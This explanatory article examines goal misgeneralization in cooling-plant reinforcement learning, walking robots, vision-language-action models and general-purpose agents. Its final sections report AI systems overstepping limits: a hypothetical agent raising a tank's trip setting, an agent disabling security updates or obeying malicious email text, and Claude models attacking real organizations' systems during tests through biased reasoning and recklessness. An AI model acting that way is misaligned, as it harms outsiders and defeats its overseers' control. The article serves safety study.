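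Each trial lasted three months. The new system and the old controller alternated daily, so both ran under similar weather and patterns of use. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The developers ran these trials themselves, but alternating days between the controllers gives much better evidence than a comparison with past operation. Engineers had also tuned the old controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. But the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines have little spare capacity, so the average over a full year could differ.

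### Bad sensors and a network that ignored its actions

Much of the work went into the data. Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly, gave physically impossible readings or drifted out of calibration, and some used different units from their limits. In one case, the thermometer in a chiller read 2 °F (about 1 °C) higher than the master thermometer in the shared pipe. The limit at the master thermometer was 45 °F, and the system learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the master thermometer is right. If the master thermometer reads low, the building gets water that is too warm while the reading stays within its limit, as happened with the heated tank when its thermometer read low.

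Facility managers could easily recognize a bad situation, but nobody had ever asked them to write down every one in advance. Their first list of limits was so strict that sometimes no combination passed. The researchers also noticed that the old controller made useful moves that the new system couldn't make under these limits, and they worked with Trane to relax them. These were specification errors in the sense used earlier, though fairly harmless ones.

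The historical records caused a more revealing problem. They covered less than a year of operation by the old controller, which followed fixed rules and never changed many of its settings. Early networks could therefore predict energy use accurately from the weather and the load alone, and they ignored the settings completely. But the program had to use these networks to compare 100,000 combinations of settings, and their predictions gave almost no basis for preferring one over another.

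As with the tank whose setpoint was always 80 °C, the cause is that the data did not vary in the respect that mattered. But the result here is a capability failure, because a system that can't tell good settings from bad ones isn't competent at anything. A partial failure would be closer to goal misgeneralization. Even after a redesign, the networks had not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affected total energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power. A program that relied on such a network could competently reduce other energy use while wasting energy on the pumps. Luo and colleagues treat this as a prediction error and do not report that the plant was optimized for the wrong quantity as a result.

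The researchers dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they wrote tests based on what cooling engineers know. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs about 700 kW of cooling, but less than one when it needs 2,800 kW. Each test changed one setting, kept everything else fixed and compared the predicted change with the expected one. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Second, they trained only on data from days when the new system was in control, because it had varied the settings. They left out the old controller's data, although they had about ten times as much of it.

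With these tests, engineers check for a misleading learned relationship without calling it goal misgeneralization. The tests depend on somebody knowing the right answer. An expert can say how a second chiller should affect the electricity bill, but would find it much harder to write such tests for everything a household robot might do.

### Whether Google's data centers count

Google had earlier used AI to cool its own data centers, and writers often cite this as industrial reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the two building trials as reinforcement learning, but not the data centers without a public primary source showing that their controller used it rather than predictive control.

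Luo and colleagues call their core reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centers. Since they worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, their statement is fairly strong evidence about the method, though it doesn't fully describe the data-center system. Part of the disagreement is about words. A program that predicts the next 15 minutes and picks the settings with the lowest predicted energy use has a lot in common with model predictive control (MPC). It differs in using neural networks trained on the plant's own data as its model, and in retraining them daily on the results of its own decisions.

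For goal misgeneralization, the label matters less than whether the written objective still takes part in choosing actions. In the cooling system it does.

### What the plants kept from conventional control

The column and the cooling plants kept most of the protections that conventional controllers have:

| Protection | Butadiene column | Cooling plants |
|---|---|---|
| Written objective | Used as a reward in training | Used in training and again for every decision |
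| Model of the process | A simulator, for training | Neural networks trained on plant data |
| Bounded actions | Rule-based limits | 59 limits on settings |
| Independent protection | Existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown | Safety checks in the building's own management system |
| Fallback | Conventional control or manual operation | The old rule-based controller |
| Proof of stability | None reported | None reported |

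The missing proofs are the largest departure from conventional practice. The companies relied instead on simulation, supervised trials and the ability to switch the policy off. According to Control Global, the ENEOS Materials manager told Yokogawa's conference that the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

The first condition for goal misgeneralization is an objective that comes out of training. The column's policy appears to meet it, because the policy learned in the simulator which valve positions to choose. The cooling system meets it only in part. Its program explicitly minimizes energy use, but it relies on a learned prediction of that use, which can leave something out.

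Both systems stayed competent as the weather changed. Yokogawa's definition of "autonomous control AI" includes the ability to handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not met before. This ability makes such a policy attractive to plant operators, but it is also one of the conditions for goal misgeneralization.

It is harder to say whether a suitable proxy exists. If the target level was the same in every simulated run, the column's policy could have learned to hold that level instead of whatever level the operators set. Yokogawa's accounts don't give the range of targets used in training. The difference would not matter as long as the plant kept the same target, and a small, supervised change of target would reveal it. This mistake is less likely in the cooling system because its objective, to use less energy, never changes. In both cases, having a fixed task probably makes a wrong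 goal much less likely to cause harm.

### What researchers and engineers worry about

Two surveys list the obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, concentrate on the amount of data needed for training, and also name stability, convergence and engineering effort. They call constraint handling in reinforcement learning "immature" and find that purely data-driven methods commonly lack interpretability.

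*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the gap between simulation studies and industrial use partly to the need for data. At the cooling trials' rate of one measurement every five minutes, the 200 million steps that Langosco and colleagues used to train their CoinRun agents would take about 1,900 years.

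Bloor and colleagues also explain that constraints are difficult because standard methods keep the average violation below a threshold, while a plant usually needs every run to be safe. If the heated tank may exceed its limit by an average of 0.1 °C per run, a policy that overshoots by 50 °C in one run out of 1,000 meets the constraint, because its average is only 0.05 °C. Historical records aren't always enough to tell whether a new policy is safe. Most industrial controllers respond to the same situation in the same way every time, so the records contain no example of what happens when a new policy responds differently.

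Neither survey lists competent pursuit of the wrong goal as an obstacle, but Bloor and colleagues describe a technique that would prevent one form of it. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives the setpoint as an input and trains on many setpoints, which would fix the tank policy that always holds 80 °C. They recommend the technique because one policy can then control a plant whose targets change. Process-control researchers can thus avoid a wrong goal for practical reasons without discussing it as a danger.

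Practitioners put similar concerns more bluntly. McMillan (2024), in *Ask the Automation Pros*, collected several experienced control engineers' views on AI. McMillan's own complaints about neural networks include inputs that vary together, data from plants that rarely change their operating point, and "bizarre extrapolation" outside the training data. McMillan recalls that process manufacturers spent many millions of dollars on expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s. The only success McMillan saw was a smart alarm, and operators elsewhere asked for the systems' announcements to be turned off.

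Another contributor, Michael Taube, wants training data to include many excursions beyond the desired limits, so that a model can learn where "the edge of the cliff" is. But McMillan reports that plants are increasingly unwilling to change setpoints or flows, even for planned experiments.

These engineers have clearly noticed that unvaried data produce misleading models. They expect such a model to predict badly, not to pursue a different goal skillfully. That expectation is sensible for the neural networks they have worked with, which mostly predict or estimate. It misses some of what can go wrong with a policy that acts, because such a policy can skillfully pursue the wrong goal.

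### Whether the failure is only unseen

Neither these deployment accounts nor the two surveys report a plant policy that competently pursued a wrong target. This may be because the protections work, or because so few plants use trained policies that nobody has had much chance to see the failure.

Deployment was rare when the surveys appeared. Lawrence and colleagues call physical implementations "sparse" and cite six process-control studies with physical tests, mostly on tuning PID controllers or on problems with few variables. The most common test equipment was a set of connected tanks. Bloor and colleagues add a few real-world uses, such as a controller for acidity in open photobioreactors. It learned by imitating a PID controller, and its developers then fine-tuned it daily.

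Reports of AI in plants can make control by trained AI seem more common than it is. The chemical company Evonik reported in November 2026 that an AI system at its plants in Marl and Antwerp had cut steam use per unit of product by about 6%. That system only recommends operating conditions, and an operator makes the final decision. A contributor to McMillan's article says an AI has run a crude-oil unit in Kawasaki since January 2024, but seems to confuse that unit with the butadiene column, so the passage doesn't establish that the crude-oil unit uses reinforcement learning.

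With so few cases, the absence of failures proves little. If half of all such projects produced a policy with a wrong goal, and the projects were independent, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that the column, the gas plant and the two cooling plants all avoided it. Four years of operation at Yokkaichi add little evidence about how often training produces the wrong goal, because they tested only one column on one task. Companies also have more reason to announce a success than a policy they abandoned. A mild case might not look like a failure, because a cooling system that neglected its pumps would still save energy, just less than it could.

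Industry has used PID control and MPC on a vast scale for decades, so rare use can't explain why they don't show goal misgeneralization. The better explanation is that engineers write the objective themselves. Trained policies are rare in industry, and that probably explains most of why engineers seldom discuss the problem in them, with fixed tasks and careful trials explaining some of it.

Trained policies may soon become more common in plants. On November 19, 2026, Yokogawa began selling a new version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, according to its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The AI runs inside the same controller as the ordinary loops, and operators monitor it from their usual screens, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard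 de CENTUM* (2026). Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Most of them may never use the new function, but it should make trained policies easier to adopt. If nobody has reported a wrong learned goal mainly because trained policies are rare, cases should appear as use spreads, first in plants where operators often change the targets.

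## Robots trained for one task and robots trained for many

When a control policy repeats one fixed task in a plant, a wrong goal has had little opportunity to show in its behavior. Robots allow a comparison, because some are trained for one task and others are meant to do whatever a person asks.

### A robot that only walks

Engineers now commonly use reinforcement learning in a simulator to train four-legged robots, such as ETH Zurich's ANYmal, to walk. An operator uses a joystick to command a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The policy receives these commands along with measurements such as joint angles and body tilt. It picks a target angle for each of the robot's 12 joints, typically 50 times a second, and a simple feedback controller in each joint moves the joint toward that angle.

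The commanded velocity works like a setpoint. A common reward for following a forward speed is

r = exp(−(v_cmd − v)²/0.25)

with both speeds in meters per second. If the operator asks for 1 m/s and the robot walks at 0.8 m/s, the reward is 0.85. If the robot stands still, the reward is 0.02.

Designers normally draw the command at random throughout training, unlike in the tank example, where the policy always held 80 °C. With commands spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, the best policy that ignores them stands still and earns 44% of the available reward, so training strongly rewards using the command to control the legs. The policy could still learn a narrower proxy. If every staircase in the simulator came with a command to go forward, the policy might keep climbing when the operator asked it to stop. But the command has only three numbers to vary, and an engineer can list the kinds of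 terrain on which to vary them.

When such a robot fails, it usually falls, perhaps because the floor is slippery or its load is heavier than any in training. A fallen robot isn't competently pursuing any velocity, so this is a capability failure.

Several of the classical assumptions still hold for the walking robot. Its designers wrote the reward, its simulator models the machine, and its motors limit what the policy can do. But it has no safe state, since cutting the power makes it fall, and usually no proof of stability. With 12 joints, it has 36 state variables, three times as many as the quadrotors that most verifiers cannot handle.

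### An instruction in place of a setpoint

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text, and train it further to imitate demonstrations by people operating robots. Examples include OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5.

An instruction such as "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" resembles a setpoint, because an operator can read and change it. But no line of code subtracts the gripper's position from the butter's. Training determines how the instruction affects the arm's movements. The tank's controller would be similar if it were a neural network with an input labeled "setpoint" and training determined how the network used that input.

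Researchers mostly compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. In most groups, each arrangement of objects also comes with only one task, so a policy can succeed by following the instruction, by recognizing the scene, or by remembering where the named object stood. All three rules fit the demonstrations, just as reaching the coin and going right both fit CoinRun's training levels.

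The training data also encourage the network to rely on the scene more than on the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *APT* that a demonstration pairs many images and movements with a single sentence, so language varies far less than the rest of the training data.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction to find out how much it matters. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still completed 69.1% of the tasks, down from 97.1%. π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, and π0 from 94.2% to 18.5%. In the LIBERO-Goal group, all ten tasks share one scene, so the picture doesn't reveal which task to do. There OpenVLA-OFT scored 10.0% and π0.5 10.2%, about what a robot would score if it picked one of the ten tasks at random and always completed it.

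### What happens when the butter moves

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to break these coincidences. They changed the objects' appearance or position, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed. π0.5 did best, scoring 38% on the LIBERO-Goal tasks after objects moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. When the researchers removed the requested bottle, the arm went to the bottle's usual position and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement.

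A success rate doesn't show what the arm did when it failed. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) recorded where the gripper first closed in tests of six vision-language-action models on five tasks that involve putting a grocery item in a basket.

In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. This can't distinguish a policy that relies on the scene from one that has memorized the object's old place, because both would go to the same spot. So in another test, they kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. A policy that relies on the scene should go to the object usually requested there. A policy that has memorized places should go to where the newly requested object stood in the demonstrations for that object, even if that spot is now empty or holds something else. The table gives the number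 of episodes in which the gripper closed at each place.

| Model | Episodes per test | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: closed at the scene's usual target | New request: closed at the requested object's old place | New request: closed on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
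| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Five of the models went to the old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never closed on the moved object. The second test divides the six models into two groups. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA take what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut, and the instruction hardly affects what they do. The three π models take an instruction shortcut, in which they respond to the words, but mostly by moving the arm to a remembered place.

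### Two routes from the words to the arm

π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, so it must have had some idea where the object was. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the network's attention, the mechanism by which each part of the input draws on other parts. When they moved an object, the attention from its name moved with it in π0.5, to about 6.4 times the average for the image. In the four other models where they measured this, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5.

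Attention alone doesn't prove that the arm uses the information. The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. It can reach the part of the network that produces movements directly, or indirectly through the parts that represent the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged.

This experiment used a stricter count. In two of the five tasks, the swap had put the requested object where a different task's object usually stands, so a policy might reach it by accident. Excluding those successes, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. It never did so when the route through the image was blocked, but did so 64 times when the direct route was blocked. Blocking the direct route also raised the number of completed tasks, counted over all five, from 15 to 81.

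One route therefore takes the arm toward the object, and the other takes it toward the object's old position. Both lead to the same place in the original scenes, so training gave π0.5 no reason to prefer the route that leads to the object. With the direct route blocked in those scenes, it still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. By contrast, blocking either route failed to make π0 reach the moved object.

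Zhang and colleagues turned this experiment into a correction. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, and at each step the network outputs a direction v in which to change them. The corrected direction is

v′ = v + 5·(v − v_a) − (v − v_b)

Here v_a is the network's output when the nouns in the instruction can't influence how it processes the main camera's image, and v_b is its output when the instruction can't directly influence the movement part. Each bracket measures one route's contribution. The correction adds five times the contribution of the route through the image and subtracts the direct route's contribution.

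On all ten tasks in this group, the share of episodes in which π0.5 first closed on the moved object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The researchers did not retrain the network or give it the objects' locations. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 using some of the starting positions they later tested on, which may slightly inflate the results.

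The correction only amplifies what the network has already learned. It raised the number of times the policy reached the moved milk carton from 0 to 46 in 50 attempts, but made no difference for the barbecue sauce, whose name had drawn little of the network's attention to the bottle. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects more than 30 cm from their usual place, even the corrected policy reached them only half the time.

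### Asking for something else

Fang and colleagues studied the other half of the problem in February 2026. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps the familiar scenes but gives 50 new instructions that the robot could carry out there. The CF stands for "counterfactual". They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the request, and whether it completed the scene's usual task instead:

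| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Completed the usual task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In one group of tasks, the researchers then removed the object needed for the usual task. Average success on the new requests rose from 20% to 40%. The models could carry out more of the new requests than they normally did, but the familiar object had interfered.

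The failures also occur on physical robots. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to control a Franka arm, with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative. In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and most demonstrations used the middle one. When the researchers asked for the left cup, the arm went to it in 2 of 10 trials, and when they asked for the right cup, it did so in 3 of 10. These samples are small, but the cups differed only in position, so a lack of grasping skill can't explain the errors.

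Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a different shortcut on a small SO-101 arm. They trained π0.5 on 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 cm, with the objects in varied positions. When they asked it to rotate the banana, it usually moved the banana back instead.

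Across four such pairs of tasks, π0.5 scored 95.8% on the combinations it had practiced and 38.2% on the swapped ones. The scoring gave one point for choosing the correct object, one for using the correct skill and one for finishing the task. A policy that always chose the correct object but used the wrong skill would score 33.3%, only slightly below π0.5's score on the swapped combinations.

### A wrong goal or a memorized movement

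These failures count as goal misgeneralization if they meet the three conditions given earlier. The first two are easy to check. The instruction is written down, but the rule that connects it to the arm is learned in training. The 199 successful reaches with the direct route blocked confirm that the demonstrations also contain good proxies.

The condition that is hard to meet is that the policy must stay competent after the shift. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models mostly replay movements they have memorized, and a gripper that closes on air does seem to be replaying a recording rather than pursuing a goal. In the terms used earlier, such a policy is a device, like the valve that stays 30% open whatever the water temperature. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor benchmark, which has several of the same authors, describes the same failures but adds that they don't by themselves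 establish memorization.

One of its experiments is evidence against the idea that the policy was simply replaying recorded movements. The researchers froze the robot's view partway through a task, so the policy kept receiving an old image, which would not affect a replay. Their figures imply that freezing the view lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 51 percentage points in otherwise undisturbed episodes, so the model was using what it saw to steer. But when the requested object moved during the task, live images helped much less, and the model succeeded only 5.4% of the time.

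Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results. They found that the part of π0.5 that produces movement pays more attention to the object as the gripper gets closer to it, so vision may guide the last few centimeters of a grasp without changing where the arm is heading. A robot that works this way does more than replay a recorded movement, but it is less capable than the CoinRun agents, which could cross levels they had never seen.

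The banana is a better example of goal misgeneralization because the arm found it in varied positions, which takes some skill, and then did the wrong thing with it. Fang and colleagues' robots also completed whole tasks that nobody had asked for, although the scene was familiar and only the instruction had changed.

Shah and colleagues' definition gives a more precise answer, because it depends on whether a little tuning would make the model perform the intended task. For π0.5 it often would. Blocking one route inside the network, without any training, raised its completed tasks from 15 to 81, and a few extra demonstrations also helped on the Franka arm. A good share of π0.5's failures therefore count as goal misgeneralization. π0's failures on moved objects look the same to an observer, but they seem more like capability failures, because neither cut revealed any hidden ability to find the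 object.

A more direct test would be to push the arm off course as it moves toward the wrong place. If it corrected its path and still arrived there, "go to the butter's old place" would be a goal and not just a recorded movement.

### What reduces the shortcuts

The obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations in which the shortcut fails. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on the Franka arm with up to two demonstrations of each alternative task. Across four of those tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one of each task and 22 with two. According to Zhang and colleagues, several other groups have also reduced shortcuts with counterfactual training data, which pair a familiar scene with a different instruction and the movements that carry it out.

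Varied training data helps robots handle some changes more than others. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, researchers trained π0.5 further on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of change, and tested it on other tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, but more than two thirds of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. For moved objects, it rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%. The designers of a walking robot can stop after randomizing three numbers, but nobody has a complete list of what to vary for a VLA.

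Xu and colleagues take another approach, first training the movement part on images and movements without language and then adding the instructions. Their method averaged 27% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 11% for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested the same method and got less favorable results. It was slightly better than π0.5 on changed requests (30.9% against 29.6%) but worse on moved objects (18.8% against 31.7%). The π0.5 scores differ widely between the two studies, so it is safer to compare methods within a study than across them.

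Tsagkas and colleagues redesigned the network to take the object's location and the skill's name as separate inputs, and hid the detailed image features half the time during training. Their model scored 91.7% on the swapped combinations. This design restores a little of what a control engineer does when writing "setpoint minus measurement", which is to decide what each input is for. But on LIBERO the model scored 88.6%, against 96.9% for the much larger π0.5, even though it received the objects' locations from the simulator. Its success fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

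It is also possible to strengthen the instruction while the robot is running. Fang and colleagues calculate the movement with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + 1.5·(a_with − a_without)

Amplifying the instruction's effect raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained model supplied the movement for the case with no instruction. On the physical arm, it raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points. But the method amplifies all of the instruction's effects, including the pull toward an object's old place. When Zhang and colleagues tried a version of it on moved objects, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes instead of 21, mostly because it went to the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

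The highest scores on LIBERO-PRO come from systems in which a general-purpose AI model directs the VLA. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which the coding agent Claude Code breaks the task into steps, calls a VLA to carry out some of them, and checks the results. It succeeded in 82.4% of episodes, compared with 50.0% for the same VLA alone. The agent had explored each task beforehand and could consult its notes. Liu and colleagues then trained a much smaller planner that reached 71.0% without notes. The near-zero scores of 2025 are therefore no longer typical of the best systems, although these systems still rely on another model to direct the VLA.

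### Where scores stand now

Scores have risen on LIBERO-Plus too. This benchmark applies seven kinds of change to LIBERO tasks, including camera angle, lighting, wording and the layout of objects, in 10,030 variations. On the leaderboard that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the original OpenVLA has 15.6% and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%. Several systems from September and October 2026 do better:

- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, which is 2.1 points above π0.5, the strongest model in its comparison.
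- *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for a model that had no extra training for LIBERO-Plus and scores 99.0% on ordinary LIBERO.
- *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0%, also without extra training.

Changes to the camera and the robot remain difficult. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58% when the camera moved and 60% when the robot changed, and *ΔWAM*'s system reached 60.9% with a moved camera. Most of these failures are probably due to limited capability, because a policy that misjudges where its gripper is can't do any task well.

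A high score on LIBERO-Plus says little about the shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on its layout changes and on the swapped groceries:

| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, changed layout | LIBERO-PRO, swapped groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 72.6% | 0.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 76.9% | 0.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 85.8% | 16.6% |
| π0.5 with the correction | 95.2% | 82.5% | 40.8% |

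The first object OpenVLA-OFT closed its gripper on was the right one in 87.7% of the layout tests and 0.2% of the swaps. Most layout changes apparently leave the object close enough to its usual place for the shortcut to keep working. Someone commissioning such a robot would learn more from swapping two objects on the table than from thousands of lighting changes, for the same reason that an engineer who doubts the tank's policy should change the setpoint.

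## General-purpose AI agents connected to industrial systems

A robot arm that misunderstands an instruction can do only what one arm can do, but the AI agents that companies now sell for office work have fewer physical limits. Such an agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out with software tools. On a plant's network, it might read documents, run programs and change settings on many machines.

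### What vendors are connecting to plants

Most products that reached plants in 2026 under the name "agent" do much less than a general-purpose agent would. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes four agents. One flags unusual patterns across thousands of instruments before the ordinary alarms sound, and another suggests what to do about them. The other two record operators' observations and write a summary for the next shift. A wrong suggestion affects the plant only if an operator acts on it. ControlRooms reports that its software runs at more than 30 plants.

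Honeywell (2026) says Experion Cognition, an addition to its plant control system, makes "recommendations and automated decisions". The company calls a trial at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi the industry's first AI autonomous operations. But the only measured result in the announcement concerns forecasting rather than control. In several pilots, the software made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents.

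Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes the product in more conventional terms. A small language model converts a plant's written operating procedures into automated instructions in advance, and the plant's experts check each one before operators can use it. The software runs on site without an internet connection, in a layer separate from the ordinary controllers.

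One of its functions does act on a control loop. When a sensor drifts, the software can replace the reading with a calculated value. Suppose it calculates the heated tank's temperature as 20 °C plus 2 °C for each 1% of valve opening. The controller then settles with the valve 30% open and the display at 80 °C. If the feed water turns 5 °C colder, the tank cools to 75 °C but the display doesn't change, because the loop no longer measures anything in the tank. A calculation that used other sensors would do better. Neither Honeywell nor Control Global specifies who approves a replacement or how an operator would reverse it.

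The Chinese automation company SUPCON has larger ambitions for its Time-series Pre-trained Transformer (TPT). TPT is a foundation model, a network trained on broad data so that it can serve many tasks. According to a company release carried by AAP, it is built for industrial time-series data, unlike a standard language model. SUPCON claims that the second version, combined with its control system, can perform closed-loop optimization in real time (ManufacturingTomorrow, 2026). Chu, who founded SUPCON, writes in *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry* that AI might replace today's advanced control and optimization software.

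The published results are more modest. Sina Finance's *人民日报报道* (2026) reports that a series run by People's Daily Online selected SUPCON's "AI-driven autonomous" plant at Jingbo Petrochemical as a national model, but this honor doesn't measure the plant's performance. CFi.CN's *中控技术工业AI落地提速 赋能流程工业智能化升级* (2026) gives figures for customers such as Wanhua Chemical: half as many alarms, warnings that are over 95% accurate, and benefits of more than 10 million yuan a year. A system that only advised operators could achieve all of these results. Yicai's *中控技术：将继续推进TPT大模型在各行业的场景落地* (2026) reports that in October, SUPCON's chairman described the industrial AI business as still being commercialized and scaled up.

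Trained systems run some plants in closed loop, as the butadiene column and the cooling trials showed. A vendor's account in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes another example, Imubit's refinery optimizers, which combine reinforcement learning with models trained on years of plant history and can adjust a unit every few minutes. These systems choose values for process variables that engineers selected beforehand. They don't write programs or look for other ways to reach their objective.

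Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reported that speakers at a trade conference in June 2026 predicted AI would not replace process control systems. They also thought that companies in the Middle East had gone furthest with industrial AI, and that North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them. The speakers worked for companies that sell industrial software, so their prediction is no more impartial than Chu's.

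### What changes when an agent chooses its own steps

Suppose a plant manager gives a general-purpose agent an account on the plant's network, a tool for running code, and the instruction "keep the heated tank from tripping".

A policy that picks a whole-number setpoint from 65 to 85 °C has 21 possible actions, and one hazard study can cover them all. A program of 200 characters can take more than 10³⁹⁵ forms. A limit of 85 °C separates safe setpoints from dangerous ones however many there are, but programs have no equivalent test. Rice's theorem in computer science shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether running it would have a particular effect, such as changing the trip setting. Engineers therefore have to restrict what the agent's account can reach instead of trying to judge each program, and this works only as long as the restrictions have no gaps.

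The instruction is another weak point. A good response would be to find out why the tank overheats, but lowering the setpoint to 60 °C or raising the trip setting to 150 °C would also keep the tank from tripping. An engineer can read in an MPC cost function how much temperature error counts against valve movement, but the instruction doesn't specify such trade-offs, so they depend on what the model learned in training. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by security agencies from five countries, gives the similar example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and might disable security updates to avoid restarts. It also warns that an agent can mistake malicious text in an email for an instruction, a risk that a setpoint field avoids because it accepts only a number.

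A general-purpose model also has abilities that its task doesn't require. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory, where AI models coped with unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment. The testers set those objectives, so the result is evidence that the models can do this, not that they are inclined to. Ability still matters because goal misgeneralization requires competence that survives a change of conditions. The tank policy that always holds 80 °C can pursue only one wrong goal competently, while a general-purpose model could pursue many.

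### Claude models in a test that was not isolated

The most detailed account of agents acting on false information about their surroundings comes from outside industry. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, and the tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

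Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, and the models' assumptions differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. It published harmful software that outside systems then installed.
- An internal research model investigated whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realized the mistake.
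- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared its name with the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and acknowledged that what a model writes is not enough to establish what it believes. It now classes the behavior as two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

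### Wrong goal, wrong belief or recklessness

If a wrong belief fully explained the models' behavior, correcting it should have changed what they did. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded incidents with altered evidence. Given clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 fits the explanation better, because it went ahead much less often when given clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

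There is also a case for calling this goal misgeneralization. In a properly isolated exercise, "get the information" and "get the information without harming outsiders" require the same actions. The open connection meant that they required different ones, and the models remained competent through 10 to 34 hours of work. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the model to be capable of the intended behavior, and Mythos 5 could evidently stand down. But the instructions never stated where the exercise ended, which is a specification error. Anthropic also found no single cause in the training. Biased reasoning occurred in reinforcement learning runs, but it did not become more common as training went on. One would expect an increase if the training had rewarded it.

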